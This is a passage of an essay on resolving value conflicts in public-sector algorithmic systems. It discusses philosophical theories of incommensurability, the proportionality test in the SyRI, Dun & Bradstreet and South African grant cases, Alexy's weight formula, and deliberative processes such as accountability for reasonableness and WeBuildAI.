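A weaker kind of priority gives harm extra weight without making it decisive. According to the harm–benefit asymmetry, the reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason for providing an equally large benefit. De Fine Licht and Folland apply this to unemployment benefits, arguing that avoiding wrongful removals should come before small efficiency gains for other recipients. Few people would object, but in this example the harm is also much larger than the benefit.

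The principle is harder to defend when the losses are equal. Suppose an agency must choose between a system that wrongly cuts off 100 current recipients and one that wrongly refuses 140 eligible applicants, and that everyone affected loses €800 a month. If cutting someone off is a harm, refusing someone is a failure to help, and a harm counts one and a half times as much as a failure to help, the agency should choose the second system, because 100 harms count as much as 150 failures to help. Forty more people would then go without money they are entitled to, even though the applicants differ from the current recipients only in having applied later.

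Losing an income often disrupts someone's life more than never receiving it, because a recipient may have signed a lease. But the agency can account for this without any asymmetry, by counting the first loss as larger. The agency could also treat a wrongful refusal as a harm, since it leaves the applicant worse off than approval would have. The asymmetry would then no longer help the agency choose between the two systems.

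De Fine Licht and Folland support the principle with an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which failing to rescue a drowning child is worse than failing to provide an equally large but less urgent benefit. Both are failures to help, so the example supports prioritizing urgent needs but has little bearing on causing harm. The asymmetry also doesn't help an agency choose between many small harms and a few severe ones, such as 10,000 mistaken fines of €20 and five wrongful evictions. It is probably most useful for putting the burden of proof on an agency that wants to take something away from people.

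### Options on a par

The small-improvement argument is meant to show why it can be a mistake for officials to conclude that options are equally good just because they agree on the facts and still can't say which is better. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) illustrates the argument with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet.

1. The person tastes both and judges that neither is better.
2. Whipped cream makes the pie better than it was.
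3. The pie with cream is still not better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, anything better than the pie would also have been better than the sorbet. They were therefore not equally good.

The same may be true of the housing options. Suppose officials judge that neither the interpretable model nor the points system is better, and engineers then raise the model's accuracy from 80% to 81%. If the two options had been equally good, the improvement would make the model the better choice, but many officials would still hesitate to choose it.

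One reply is that the officials may lack information, and more study might show that one option is better. Chang answers that people can sometimes be certain enough, particularly about their own tastes, that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. This answer is less convincing for housing, where officials know little about how each system will affect thousands of applicants.

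Another objection is that the argument may only reveal vagueness. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the argument doesn't distinguish options that can't be compared from options whose relation is indeterminate because "better than" is vague. The range for *r* shows how this could happen. With rates between 1 and 3, the interpretable model beats the points system at every rate only if its accuracy is above 84%, and loses at every rate only if its accuracy is below 76%. In between, the answer depends on the rate, so going from 80% to 81% doesn't settle which is better, though on this view a big enough improvement would.

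Chang proposes a fourth relation, being on a par, which holds when two options are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. *Incommensurable Values*, Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the argument for this relation by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. The argument uses an imaginary line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. A small difference in one respect can't make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor before that, and so on back to Michelangelo.

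Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". The argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, which would imply that a single grain is a heap. The objection weakens Chang's argument but doesn't show that the fourth relation is impossible, and philosophers still disagree about it.

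These theories have different consequences for an agency. If two options are equally good, it can toss a coin or choose on the basis of a trivial advantage. If officials don't know which option is better, they should gather more evidence first. If the problem is vagueness, they can choose a precise meaning for the vague term, as long as they admit that another would also have been reasonable. If the options are on a par, more evidence won't show that either is better, but Chang thinks that people can rationally commit to one and so give themselves a reason to choose it. For example, a city could commit to treating groups equally and choose the points system for that reason. But a commitment can't justify an option that the city has good reason to reject.

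Later choices should follow the same commitment. Suppose the city starts with the 81% version of the interpretable model, switches to the points system because it isn't worse, and later switches to the 80% version for the same reason. Each step looks acceptable, but the city ends up with a worse version of the model it started with. De Fine Licht cites a similar warning from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou about repeatedly choosing at random between options that can't be ranked.

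Software can hide these situations because a program that maximises a weighted score always reports a winner or a tie. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that AI agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to recognise incommensurable options. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's proposal for systems that recognise when options are on a par. Until such systems exist, an analyst can provide some of the same information by running the comparison at every reasonable rate and telling officials where the winner changes.

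### One value, ranked values or no answer

In *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, Petersen (2021) compares three views on whether every value conflict has a correct answer, using the example of algorithms that help judges predict reoffending. Suppose the most accurate algorithm is secret because its maker would not sell it otherwise, and no open algorithm is as accurate.

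According to value monism, only one thing is valuable in itself. A utilitarian, for example, would choose whichever algorithm produces the most well-being and would care about transparency only as a means to well-being. According to the ranking view, some values take priority over others. According to the third view, some conflicts have no resolution, either because neither option is morally preferable or because both are right.

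Monism gives every conflict an answer in theory. But its supporters disagree about what well-being consists of (pleasure, satisfied desires, or things such as friendship and autonomy) and about whether secret algorithms reduce it. Critics add that people care about many values. Petersen replies that common moral beliefs have been badly wrong before, as with slavery, and that a monist can still treat privacy and transparency as useful rules.

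The ranking view has a simpler problem, which is that the usual lists of AI values are unranked. The nearest thing to a ranking that Petersen found was a 2020 European Commission document that put human flourishing, progress and innovation above the rest. Officials who followed it would still not know how to rank those three against each other, or accuracy against transparency.

Petersen defends accepting irresolvable conflicts as the most realistic view for practical decisions, since the other two views still leave officials with conflicts. These remaining conflicts are a good reason to expect disagreement, but they don't show that there is no right answer. Two utilitarians who disagree about the effects of a secret algorithm disagree about a fact, and one of them may be wrong. Accepting that some conflicts are irresolvable also makes it easy to stop thinking too early, because nobody has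 a reliable test for telling an irresolvable conflict from a difficult one.

The housing office can rule out the queue without settling this dispute, because the queue loses on all three views if accuracy and equality are the only values at stake. The views differ on the other two options. A monist would choose the interpretable model if unequal errors don't reduce well-being beyond the harm each error does. Someone who ranks equality first would choose the points system. Someone who thinks some conflicts between values can't be resolved could choose either, but would still need a way to decide. A coin toss would be impartial, but it would give rejected applicants no reason for the rule that kept them from getting a home. For this reason, de Fine Licht leaves such choices to deliberation followed by a vote, as the philosophers Anders Herlitz and Karim Sadek propose.

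## Applying the proportionality test

A city can't settle by weighing, or by a vote, what the law forbids. Automated systems often limit a legal right such as privacy, and a government may usually do that only if it can justify the limit. In Europe and many other places, judges assess the justification with the proportionality test, which consists of four questions:

- Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
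- Is it suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim?
- Is it necessary, or would something that limits the right less work just as well?
- Is the gain worth the loss to the right?

A measure has to pass all four parts of the test. Suitability and necessity depend mostly on facts, and a measure that fails either one, such as a fraud check that finds no fraud, can be rejected without weighing the conflicting values.

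### The evidence for each question

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes an early Dutch project, begun in 2005, in which officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Suppose a city runs a similar check on 10,000 recipients (the figures in this example are invented), because very low water use can mean that someone who claims as a single person lives with a partner elsewhere.

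The city wants to stop payments to people who aren't entitled to them, which is a legitimate aim. To test suitability, it investigates the 200 addresses with the most suspicious water figures and finds 60 undeclared partners. It also investigates 200 addresses chosen at random and finds six, so the water figures clearly help to find undeclared partners.

To test necessity, the city asks the water company to send only a list of addresses with almost no consumption, so that officials never see anyone else's figures. If the list also leads to 60 cases, the full transfer of data is unnecessary because it is a dominated option, worse for privacy and no better at finding fraud. If the list leads to only 45 cases, the full transfer passes the necessity test, and the city has to decide whether 15 more cases justify the extra intrusion. It should also take into account the 140 households it investigated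 without finding fraud.

| Question | Evidence for an automated system | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | A law or decision that states the purpose before launch, and a budget consistent with it | Legislators and ministers |
| Suitability | Pilot results compared with a random sample and the current process | The agency, with its supplier's data |
| Necessity | The same tests on less intrusive options | The agency, though the people affected can propose options |
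| Balance | Error rates for each group, the harm to people flagged, and the safeguards | The agency for the rates, the people affected for the harm |

The public body should carry most of this burden, because it chose the system and holds the data. South Africa's Constitutional Court took this view in a case about Johannesburg's water policy, holding that a government must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. The Dutch case shows that judges don't always demand this much.

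### SyRI and the secret risk model

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch system for linking government records to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Bodies such as municipalities and the tax administration could ask the social affairs minister to run it on a neighbourhood. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including people's work, fines, taxes, property and housing. A model assigned points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones. People who scored above a threshold could be the subject of a risk report, which officials could keep for two years without having to tell them.

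Several civil society groups sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It allows a government to interfere only if the law provides for this and doing so is necessary in a democratic society for one of several aims, including the country's economic well-being.

Both sides agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest the figures. The court accepted the pressing social need for action, which OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls somewhat disappointing.

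The claimants also argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results. The court replied that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system was effective, and that SyRI was not an unsuitable instrument. This is a low standard. The figures on the extent of fraud don't show how much of it SyRI could find.

The claimants suggested a less intrusive alternative to SyRI, which was to make checks stricter when people first apply. The court found that the claimants had supplied too few facts to show that such checks would make SyRI unnecessary. The burden of showing this therefore fell on groups that had no access to the government's data.

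SyRI failed at the balancing stage. The state had refused to disclose the model and its indicators, even to the judges, because people could then adapt their behaviour. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but the court could not check this. People named in a risk report could hardly contest it without knowing what had produced it. No one could establish whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. This mattered more because the government had used SyRI only in "problem" districts.

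The other main defect was the amount of data. The court found it hard to think of any personal data that the 17 categories left out. Each participating body judged whether its own records were needed, and no independent reviewer considered the combined effect before a project began. The board that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

The ruling is narrow. The court did not forbid risk profiles, and it left open the possibility of secrecy if other legal safeguards made up for it. It also rejected the claimants' demand that the state disclose the model. The safeguards were so weak that the judges did not have to decide how much fraud would justify how much intrusion. A new law that used fewer kinds of data and required independent approval of each project might have passed the proportionality test.

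The state had some reason to keep its indicators secret. One of its examples of a suspicious pattern was a person who rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles in a short time. Someone who knew this could put the garages in a friend's name. That is a reason to hide the indicators from the public, but it doesn't explain why a judge couldn't see them.

### A right to explanation against a trade secret

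Five years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a different kind of secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, the firm told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. The firm said that trade secrets prevented it from telling her more.

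The court held that people subject to solely automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. This makes the conflict smaller because a firm could, for example, tell a customer that two late payments had moved them below its threshold without revealing how it calculates every score.

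But the customer also needs to know that the explanation is true, and checking it can require access to trade secrets. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it had given the customer on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that a regulator or court can examine such material in private and decide how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU did not accept a rule that settled the balance between access and secrecy without examining the individual case.

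Dun & Bradstreet is a private firm, but an agency that buys software may face the same claim from its supplier. EU law also lets legislators restrict access to information for certain public purposes, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

Private inspection could have let the Dutch judges check how SyRI worked. It would have helped the people in its files less, because a judge reading a risk report may miss an error, such as an old address, that the person concerned would spot at once.

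### The South African grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. From April 2022 people could apply only online. An automated process looked for applicants' names in government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and checked deposits into their bank accounts. By the time of the court case the grant was R370 a month, and an applicant whose deposits exceeded R624 in a month did not qualify.

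In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa struck down both checks and the online-only rule. The constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, and requires the state to take reasonable measures to achieve this within its available resources. Twala relied on that right and on the right to equality. He did not go through the four questions of the proportionality test, but his findings correspond mainly to the questions about aim and suitability.

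He agreed that the government may guard against fraud and mistaken payments, but concluded that it was using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. The government had budgeted for 10.5 million recipients although it estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified. The National Treasury denied this and said the checks only removed people who weren't entitled to the grant.

The checks were also inaccurate. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. The applicants cited a 2021 report suggesting that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%, were wrongly rejected. The bank check counted every deposit as income, including loans and money held for a relative. The Treasury replied that applicants could appeal, but the rules did not let them submit new evidence, so they couldn't show that a deposit had been a loan.

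The finding about inaccuracy is stronger than the one about purpose, which Twala inferred largely from the budget and from the government's continued use of checks it knew to be faulty. The falling number of recipients is also weak evidence about automation. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, says the new digital process caused the number to fall to 5.6 million. But the April 2022 rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, before a settlement raised it to R624. Gaffley adds that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful.

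The ruling is not final. Twala gave the government leave to appeal because of the case's complexity and seriousness, according to allAfrica, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as Twala ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

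### Alexy's weight formula

Judges have the most freedom when they balance a measure's benefit against its harm to a right. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy argues that they can still do this rationally. In his theory, rights and public goals are principles that a state should fulfil as far as possible. The more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to serve the other. *Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) compares balancing with subsumption, the ordinary legal step of applying a rule to the facts. Alexy's weight formula is meant to show that balancing has a definite structure too.

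For a conflict between privacy (p) and fraud prevention (f), the formula can be written like this:

Weight of privacy = (I<sub>p</sub> × A<sub>p</sub> × R<sub>p</sub>) / (I<sub>f</sub> × A<sub>f</sub> × R<sub>f</sub>)

I<sub>p</sub> is how seriously the measure would harm privacy, and I<sub>f</sub> is how seriously fraud prevention would suffer without it. Alexy scores a light effect as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. A is each principle's general importance. R is the reliability of the evidence, scored as 1 if the factual claims are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. Privacy prevails if the result is above 1, and fraud prevention if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, and the legislature may choose.

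The Dutch judges used no numbers, but SyRI can illustrate the method. Suppose privacy and fraud prevention matter equally in general, so that A cancels out. The intrusion is serious and certain. Without SyRI, the loss to fraud prevention would also be serious, but it is only plausible that the system works:

(4 × 1) / (4 × ½) = 2

Privacy prevails. If the state had proved that SyRI worked, R<sub>f</sub> would have risen to 1 and the result would have been a tie. If it had also collected less data, so that the intrusion was only moderate, the result would have been ½ and the system could have gone ahead. Keeping evidence secret therefore weakens an agency's case, because unproven claims get a lower R<sub>f</sub>.

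### Objections to balancing

*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* discusses two opposite complaints, that balancing constrains the state too little and that it constrains the state too much. Critics who think it constrains the state too little, including the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argue that a right loses its force once a judge can weigh it against a policy goal. For example, fraud can cost hundreds of millions of euros, and a large enough total might seem to justify almost any intrusion on a few thousand people.

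Defenders of the test can reply that the right to private life is not absolute. Article 8 allows limits on it, and an agency that could never look at anyone's income couldn't run a means-tested benefit. The law also exempts some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, from balancing. Legislators can add narrower absolute bans, such as one on using nationality to select people for fraud checks. The objection is a good argument for a few such bans, but it doesn't show that officials can avoid weighing privacy in general.

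Critics complain that balancing binds the state too much. If every law has to strike the right balance, judges can replace the legislature's choices with their own. Alexy leaves legislators some freedom by letting them choose when the competing values tie, and both courts promised restraint. The Dutch judges said it was not their task to decide what social value each interest had. Twala declined to set the amount of the grant, but he declared the existing amount unconstitutional and ordered a plan to increase it, so a restrained ruling may still cost a government a lot of money.

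Critics of the formula say that its numbers conceal judgment. Riehm, a legal scholar, argues that Alexy's scale is not transparent and that the method is formally flawed. The choice of scale can change the outcome. Suppose that, in the example, a judge instead considers the intrusion moderate and certain, and the loss to fraud prevention serious but only plausible. On Alexy's scale the result is 2 / (4 × ½) = 1, a tie. If "serious" counted as 3 instead of 4, the result would be 2 / (3 × ½), or about 1.33, and privacy would prevail, even though the judge's opinion of the case was the same. Grading two incommensurable values also does not give them a common unit.

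The best reply is that the formula only checks whether a conclusion follows from the judgments behind it, and a judge must still defend each of those judgments. The losing side can see what to challenge in "a serious intrusion supported by weak evidence", but not in "the balance favours privacy". This reply is convincing, but it mostly supports giving verbal grades and reasons for them, which an agency could do without the arithmetic. If the agency keeps the arithmetic, it should treat any result that changes with the numerical scale chosen as undecided.

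### What courts cannot do

Courts usually act late. The SyRI law took effect in January 2014, and the government had launched five projects under it by the time the judgment came in February 2020. The Austrian customer won a final decision against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the EU court ruled in February 2025. South Africans who lost their grant under the rules of April 2022 have waited more than four years for a final answer.

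Judges also decide one dispute at a time, as the title of Meuwese's case note on SyRI, *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time* (2020), suggests. The Dutch ruling left the general law on sharing data between agencies in place, and once the judges had found a breach of Article 8, they did not examine the claimants' other arguments. A system that nobody has the money or knowledge to challenge may never reach a court.

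A lawsuit can still improve a policy before the case ends. Johannesburg kept amending its water policy while it was being sued, and the Constitutional Court thought that having to explain the policy had exposed its flaws. But a lawsuit can also delay reform. South Africa's government has drafted a permanent income support policy to replace the grant, but Damons reports that the Treasury insisted on waiting for the appeal judgment before taking the policy further.

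Courts also don't usually choose the better design. Twala made one simple change himself when he added the agency's offices as a place to apply. But if his ruling stands, the agency can establish need under the current rules only from an applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire. A better bank check might average deposits over several months and let applicants explain unusual ones. As a fallback, the applicants had suggested that the agency report within six months on how it would correct the check's errors, and ignore the check's results until then. Twala struck the check down instead, so the case didn't establish whether a repaired version could protect both the budget and the people entitled to the grant.

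## Deciding by deliberation and vote

If the interpretable model and the points system are both lawful, the housing office still has to choose between them. More analysis won't help, because reasonable exchange rates between accuracy and equality run from 1 to 3, and the better option changes at 2. De Fine Licht would let a fair process decide. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Some value conflicts have no single correct answer.
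2. An agency owes reasons to the people its decisions affect.
3. A fair process can make one of several acceptable options legitimate.

### Testing the premises

According to *Incommensurability and democratic deliberation in bioethics* (Eyal, 2024), several philosophers, including Norman Daniels, Ruth Chang and Anders Herlitz, believe that reason sometimes doesn't determine which compromise between two values to choose. The health policy scholar Chris Ham, quoted in *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, drew the practical conclusion that due process is an important justification where there is no right answer.

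It is hard to prove that there is no correct exchange rate between values, but the case for deliberating and voting doesn't depend on proving it. People who think there is a correct rate still disagree about what it is, and none of them can prove their answer to the others. They may find it easier to agree on how to decide.

The weaker claim changes what the process has to achieve. In Rawls's pure procedural justice, such as a series of fair bets, no independent standard exists for the result, so whatever a fair procedure produces is fair. A criminal trial is different, because the defendant either did or didn't commit the crime, and a fair trial can still convict an innocent person. If choosing a housing system is like a bet, the process only has to be fair, but if it is like a trial, the process must also be good at finding the right answer, which requires evidence and expertise. An agency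 that can't tell which case it faces should design its process to meet both requirements.

The duty to give reasons is strongest when a decision can leave someone without a home, so choosing between the two systems by coin toss would not meet that duty.

*Public involvement in the priority setting activities* separates legitimacy, the moral authority of the people who decide, from fairness, the conditions that make the result morally acceptable. If a housing office held a fair meeting to decide a question that only the elected council may settle, the decision would still lack legitimacy. A meeting also cannot make every option acceptable. Reading applicants' social media without consent would break the city's side constraint even if the vote for it were unanimous.

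Charlton and DiStefano warn in *The ethical canary* that procedures may not be enough to ensure a just result. In *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, Herlitz (2024) combines the two approaches. He keeps substantive criteria and gives the process a significant role where they can't rank the options, so the procedure is "pure" only within limits set by other arguments.

### Accountability for reasonableness

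The best-known account of such a process comes from health care, where hospitals and insurers have to decide which treatments to pay for. Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin called theirs accountability for reasonableness, and Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, published an update. Researchers have used it to examine hospitals in Uganda, in *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, and in Canada, in *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say*. It has four conditions:

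- **Relevance:** decisions rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant.
- **Publicity:** the public can see the decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the institution can change it in response.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

Fair-minded people, in this account, want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. For the housing office, the model's lower error rate is a relevant reason to choose it, but a family tie to the supplier is not. Some reasons are harder to classify. A councillor may prefer the points system because voters find it easy to follow, which could reflect respect for the public or concern about the next election. The condition rules out bad reasons but assigns no weights to good ones, so two fair-minded people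 can still disagree about how much of one value to give up for another.

Daniels and Sabin also expected open and consistent procedures to make decisions more acceptable to the people affected. *Does accountability for reasonableness work* sets out a plan to use an audit tool to evaluate decision-making by England's clinical commissioning groups, the local bodies that then bought health services. Such an audit can establish whether an institution follows the conditions, but it does not by itself show whether following them leads to better decisions.

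### De Fine Licht's eight steps

De Fine Licht includes a similar process in a longer framework for public AI. The examples in the table apply it to the housing office.

| Step | What the agency does | Housing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defines the values and how to measure them | Measures accuracy against a full assessment of need |
| 2 | Works out what kind of conflict it faces | Finds that the error gap affects equality, a basic public value |
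| 3 | Rules out inferior options | Drops the queue and the deep model |
| 4 | Looks for technical improvements | Asks engineers to narrow the four-point gap |
| 5 | Holds a structured deliberation | Convenes a panel on the two remaining systems |
| 6 | Votes, publishes its reasons and plans monitoring | Announces the choice and the votes |
| 7 | Sets up appeals and regular reviews | Reconsiders the choice after a year |
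| 8 | Arranges enforcement | Has an outside auditor check the process |

The process has to meet six conditions. Four closely match Daniels and Sabin's, and de Fine Licht adds inclusion and fair terms of cooperation. Inclusion requires balancing the people who receive a service, those who pay for it and those who work in it, and actively seeking out groups that agencies usually miss. Fair cooperation requires mutual respect, teaching participants what the technology can and can't do, and helping people who aren't used to this kind of argument.

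Agencies can use the framework at three levels. At the strategic level, politicians and senior officials decide on policy after public consultation. At the tactical level, department heads turn the policy into purchasing requirements and guidelines. At the operational level, front-line managers and technical staff deal with day-to-day conflicts.

For the Swedish employment service, de Fine Licht proposes a strategic committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, unions, employers and experts in law, technology, ethics and the labour market. It would publish its minutes, hold public hearings and decide, for instance, whether to use a neural network that is slightly more accurate but that people can't understand. Each month, managers below it would review the cases in which caseworkers had overridden the tool. The agency had none of this when it launched the tool, so the framework has not yet been tested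 in practice there, although a summary in the paper describes the committee as already established.

The order of the steps has two weaknesses. Structured deliberation with the people affected begins only at step 5, after somebody has listed the values, chosen the measures and discarded options. As the queue example showed, adding simplicity to the list of values can keep an option that would otherwise be discarded. The agency should therefore show participants the list and the discarded options, and let them reopen either. Step 4 should also come before step 3, because a redesign might save an option that step 3 would eliminate.

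De Fine Licht also applies the relevance condition too strictly. Arguments in the Swedish committee would have to refer to core public values such as democracy and legality, and "not merely efficiency". But efficiency is one of the six official Swedish values, and for a jobseeker waiting for a decision it may be the most important one.

### Why deliberation comes before the vote

In *Social Choice, Nondeterminacy, and Public Reasoning*, Herlitz and Sadek (2021) argue that when independent criteria eliminate some options but can't rank the rest, society should deliberate to generate new reasons. In de Fine Licht's account of their proposal, the final choice is then made by vote.

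Suppose members of the group that gets more errors under the interpretable model tell the panel that the city kept their parents out of public housing for decades. The four-point gap then looks like the continuation of an old wrong, and some panel members raise the exchange rate they consider fair. A sceptic could reply that the history mattered all along, so the panel discovered a reason rather than created one. If so, it may have been possible to rank the options from the start, though the panel still had to hear the testimony.

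Voting without discussion can also leave a group with no coherent reason for its decision. Moen's *Collectivizing Public Reason* discusses how people who each reason consistently can produce an inconsistent result together. Suppose three panel members agree to adopt the model only if it is accurate enough and its gap is small enough.

| Member | Accurate enough? | Gap small enough? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
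| Amira | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The office would have to announce that it is rejecting the model even though the model meets both conditions. If the members talk before voting, they can notice this problem and agree to vote on the two conditions and accept the decision that follows from those votes. Moen defends deliberation partly because it gives members an incentive to share information.

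*Aggregating out of indeterminacy* (2017) argues instead that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, can settle what public reasons leave open. A vote can pick an option, but it doesn't give the losing side a reason, and an applicant left without a home will ask for one. The vote is still necessary because a discussion may never end in agreement and the office has homes to allocate.

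### Models that vote on food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried a process in which participants built computer models of their own views and the models voted. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly, but sending it to needier places could mean longer drives for volunteers.

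Participants first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, when they last received a donation and other factors. A program used each participant's answers to build a model of how much each factor mattered to them. Most participants later wrote their own scoring rules too. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten said the model represented their views better and five chose their own rules.

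For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The system gives each recipient points based on its rank in each list and adds them up, a method called the Borda rule. A staff member sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

The participants weighted the votes by group, on average giving the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Staff got the largest share mostly because they knew the whole operation. Three staff members shared the 46%, so each of their models counted about five times as much as the model of one recipient organisation. These weights may suit a charity whose staff people trust, but a benefits agency that copied them would hold almost half the votes on how to treat its own claimants.

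Lee and colleagues tested the combined system on 1,760 past donations. The half of recipients that received the least got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5% when staff made the decisions. The median poverty rate in the recipients' areas rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

The system therefore did better than the staff on both equity and distance, so replacing the charity's old practice would not have required sacrificing either. This makes the test weaker evidence of how well voting settles conflicts in which one value has to give way. The test also can't show that participation caused the improvement, because nobody compared the system with an algorithm that engineers had designed alone. And it was a simulation, so the system's decisions had not yet affected anyone.

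Participants said the process made them trust the algorithm more, but one volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw that its staff gave less weight than she did to poverty and access to food. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

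### How benefit recipients see faster decisions

It is difficult to speak accurately on someone else's behalf. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain across three surveys, asking whether they would accept more wrongful rejections in return for faster benefit decisions. Some participants answered for themselves, while others guessed how the other group would answer, with claimants guessing for non-claimants and non-claimants for claimants.

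| Survey | Participants | Average trade-off accepted | How claimants differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 987, of whom 20% were claimants | 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections per week saved | 5.9 points less willing to use AI |
| UK, September 2022 | 1,462, of whom 48% were claimants | 5 percentage points per week saved | 5.7 points less willing |
| US, December 2024 | 800, of whom 50% were claimants | 0.2 percentage points per 1% cut in waiting time | Gave speed about half as much weight |

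In the first two surveys, people rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the third, they chose between pairs of AI programs, and the two groups gave fairly similar weight to accuracy.

People who did not claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the first survey and 4.2 in the second. Paying the British participants a small bonus for each accurate guess did not remove the error. Having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing a claimant did not appear to help either. Claimants guessed better in Britain, where their average error was under one point and could have been due to chance. In the first American survey, they were also off by 4.8 points.

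These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and both groups reacted to the same things. But when one group is small, an average hides even a modest difference. In the first survey, claimants were about a fifth of those answering for themselves, so the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. A government that followed the overall average would mostly be following people who don't depend on the decision.

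The surveys are a limited guide to policy because their scenarios were hypothetical. In those scenarios, the AI never made fewer mistakes than public servants, so the answers also don't show what claimants would think of a more accurate system.

The evidence is mixed on whether fair procedures win acceptance. In the British survey, telling people that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. The Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), describes a slight increase in trust, but the measured effect on preferences could easily be due to chance. De Fine Licht cites other research in which acceptance did depend on appeals and transparency. Agencies should offer appeals either way, because appeals correct mistakes.

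### Running the process

The housing office could invite a panel of 25 people, with 13 applicants and recent tenants, seven other residents and five caseworkers. It should draw the names by lottery within each group rather than ask for volunteers. Lee and colleagues relied on volunteers who answered an email, and all but one of their participants were white. Payment, childcare and evening meetings would help people attend who otherwise couldn't. Applicants need to take part themselves because other people's guesses about their views are unreliable.

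The panel should get the raw error rates for each group, a list of the options that were discarded and why, and an account of what a wrong decision does to a family. Percentage changes need a baseline, because "10% more wrongful rejections" could mean a rise from 30% to 33% or from 30% to 40%. The third survey avoided this ambiguity by stating both rates.

The office should also ask the question in more than one way. At 412 Food Rescue, a staff member prioritised poverty and income when she wrote general rules, but travel time when she compared particular recipients. Neither answer is clearly her real view. A panel that has discussed both the principle and some example cases can at least see where its answers conflict.

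Before the first meeting, the office has to tell participants which questions are open and which the law or the elected council has already settled. Amsterdam's officials wanted the Participation Council's help improving their model, but the Council did not want a model at all. If the panel can't recommend having no model, the office should say so in the invitation.

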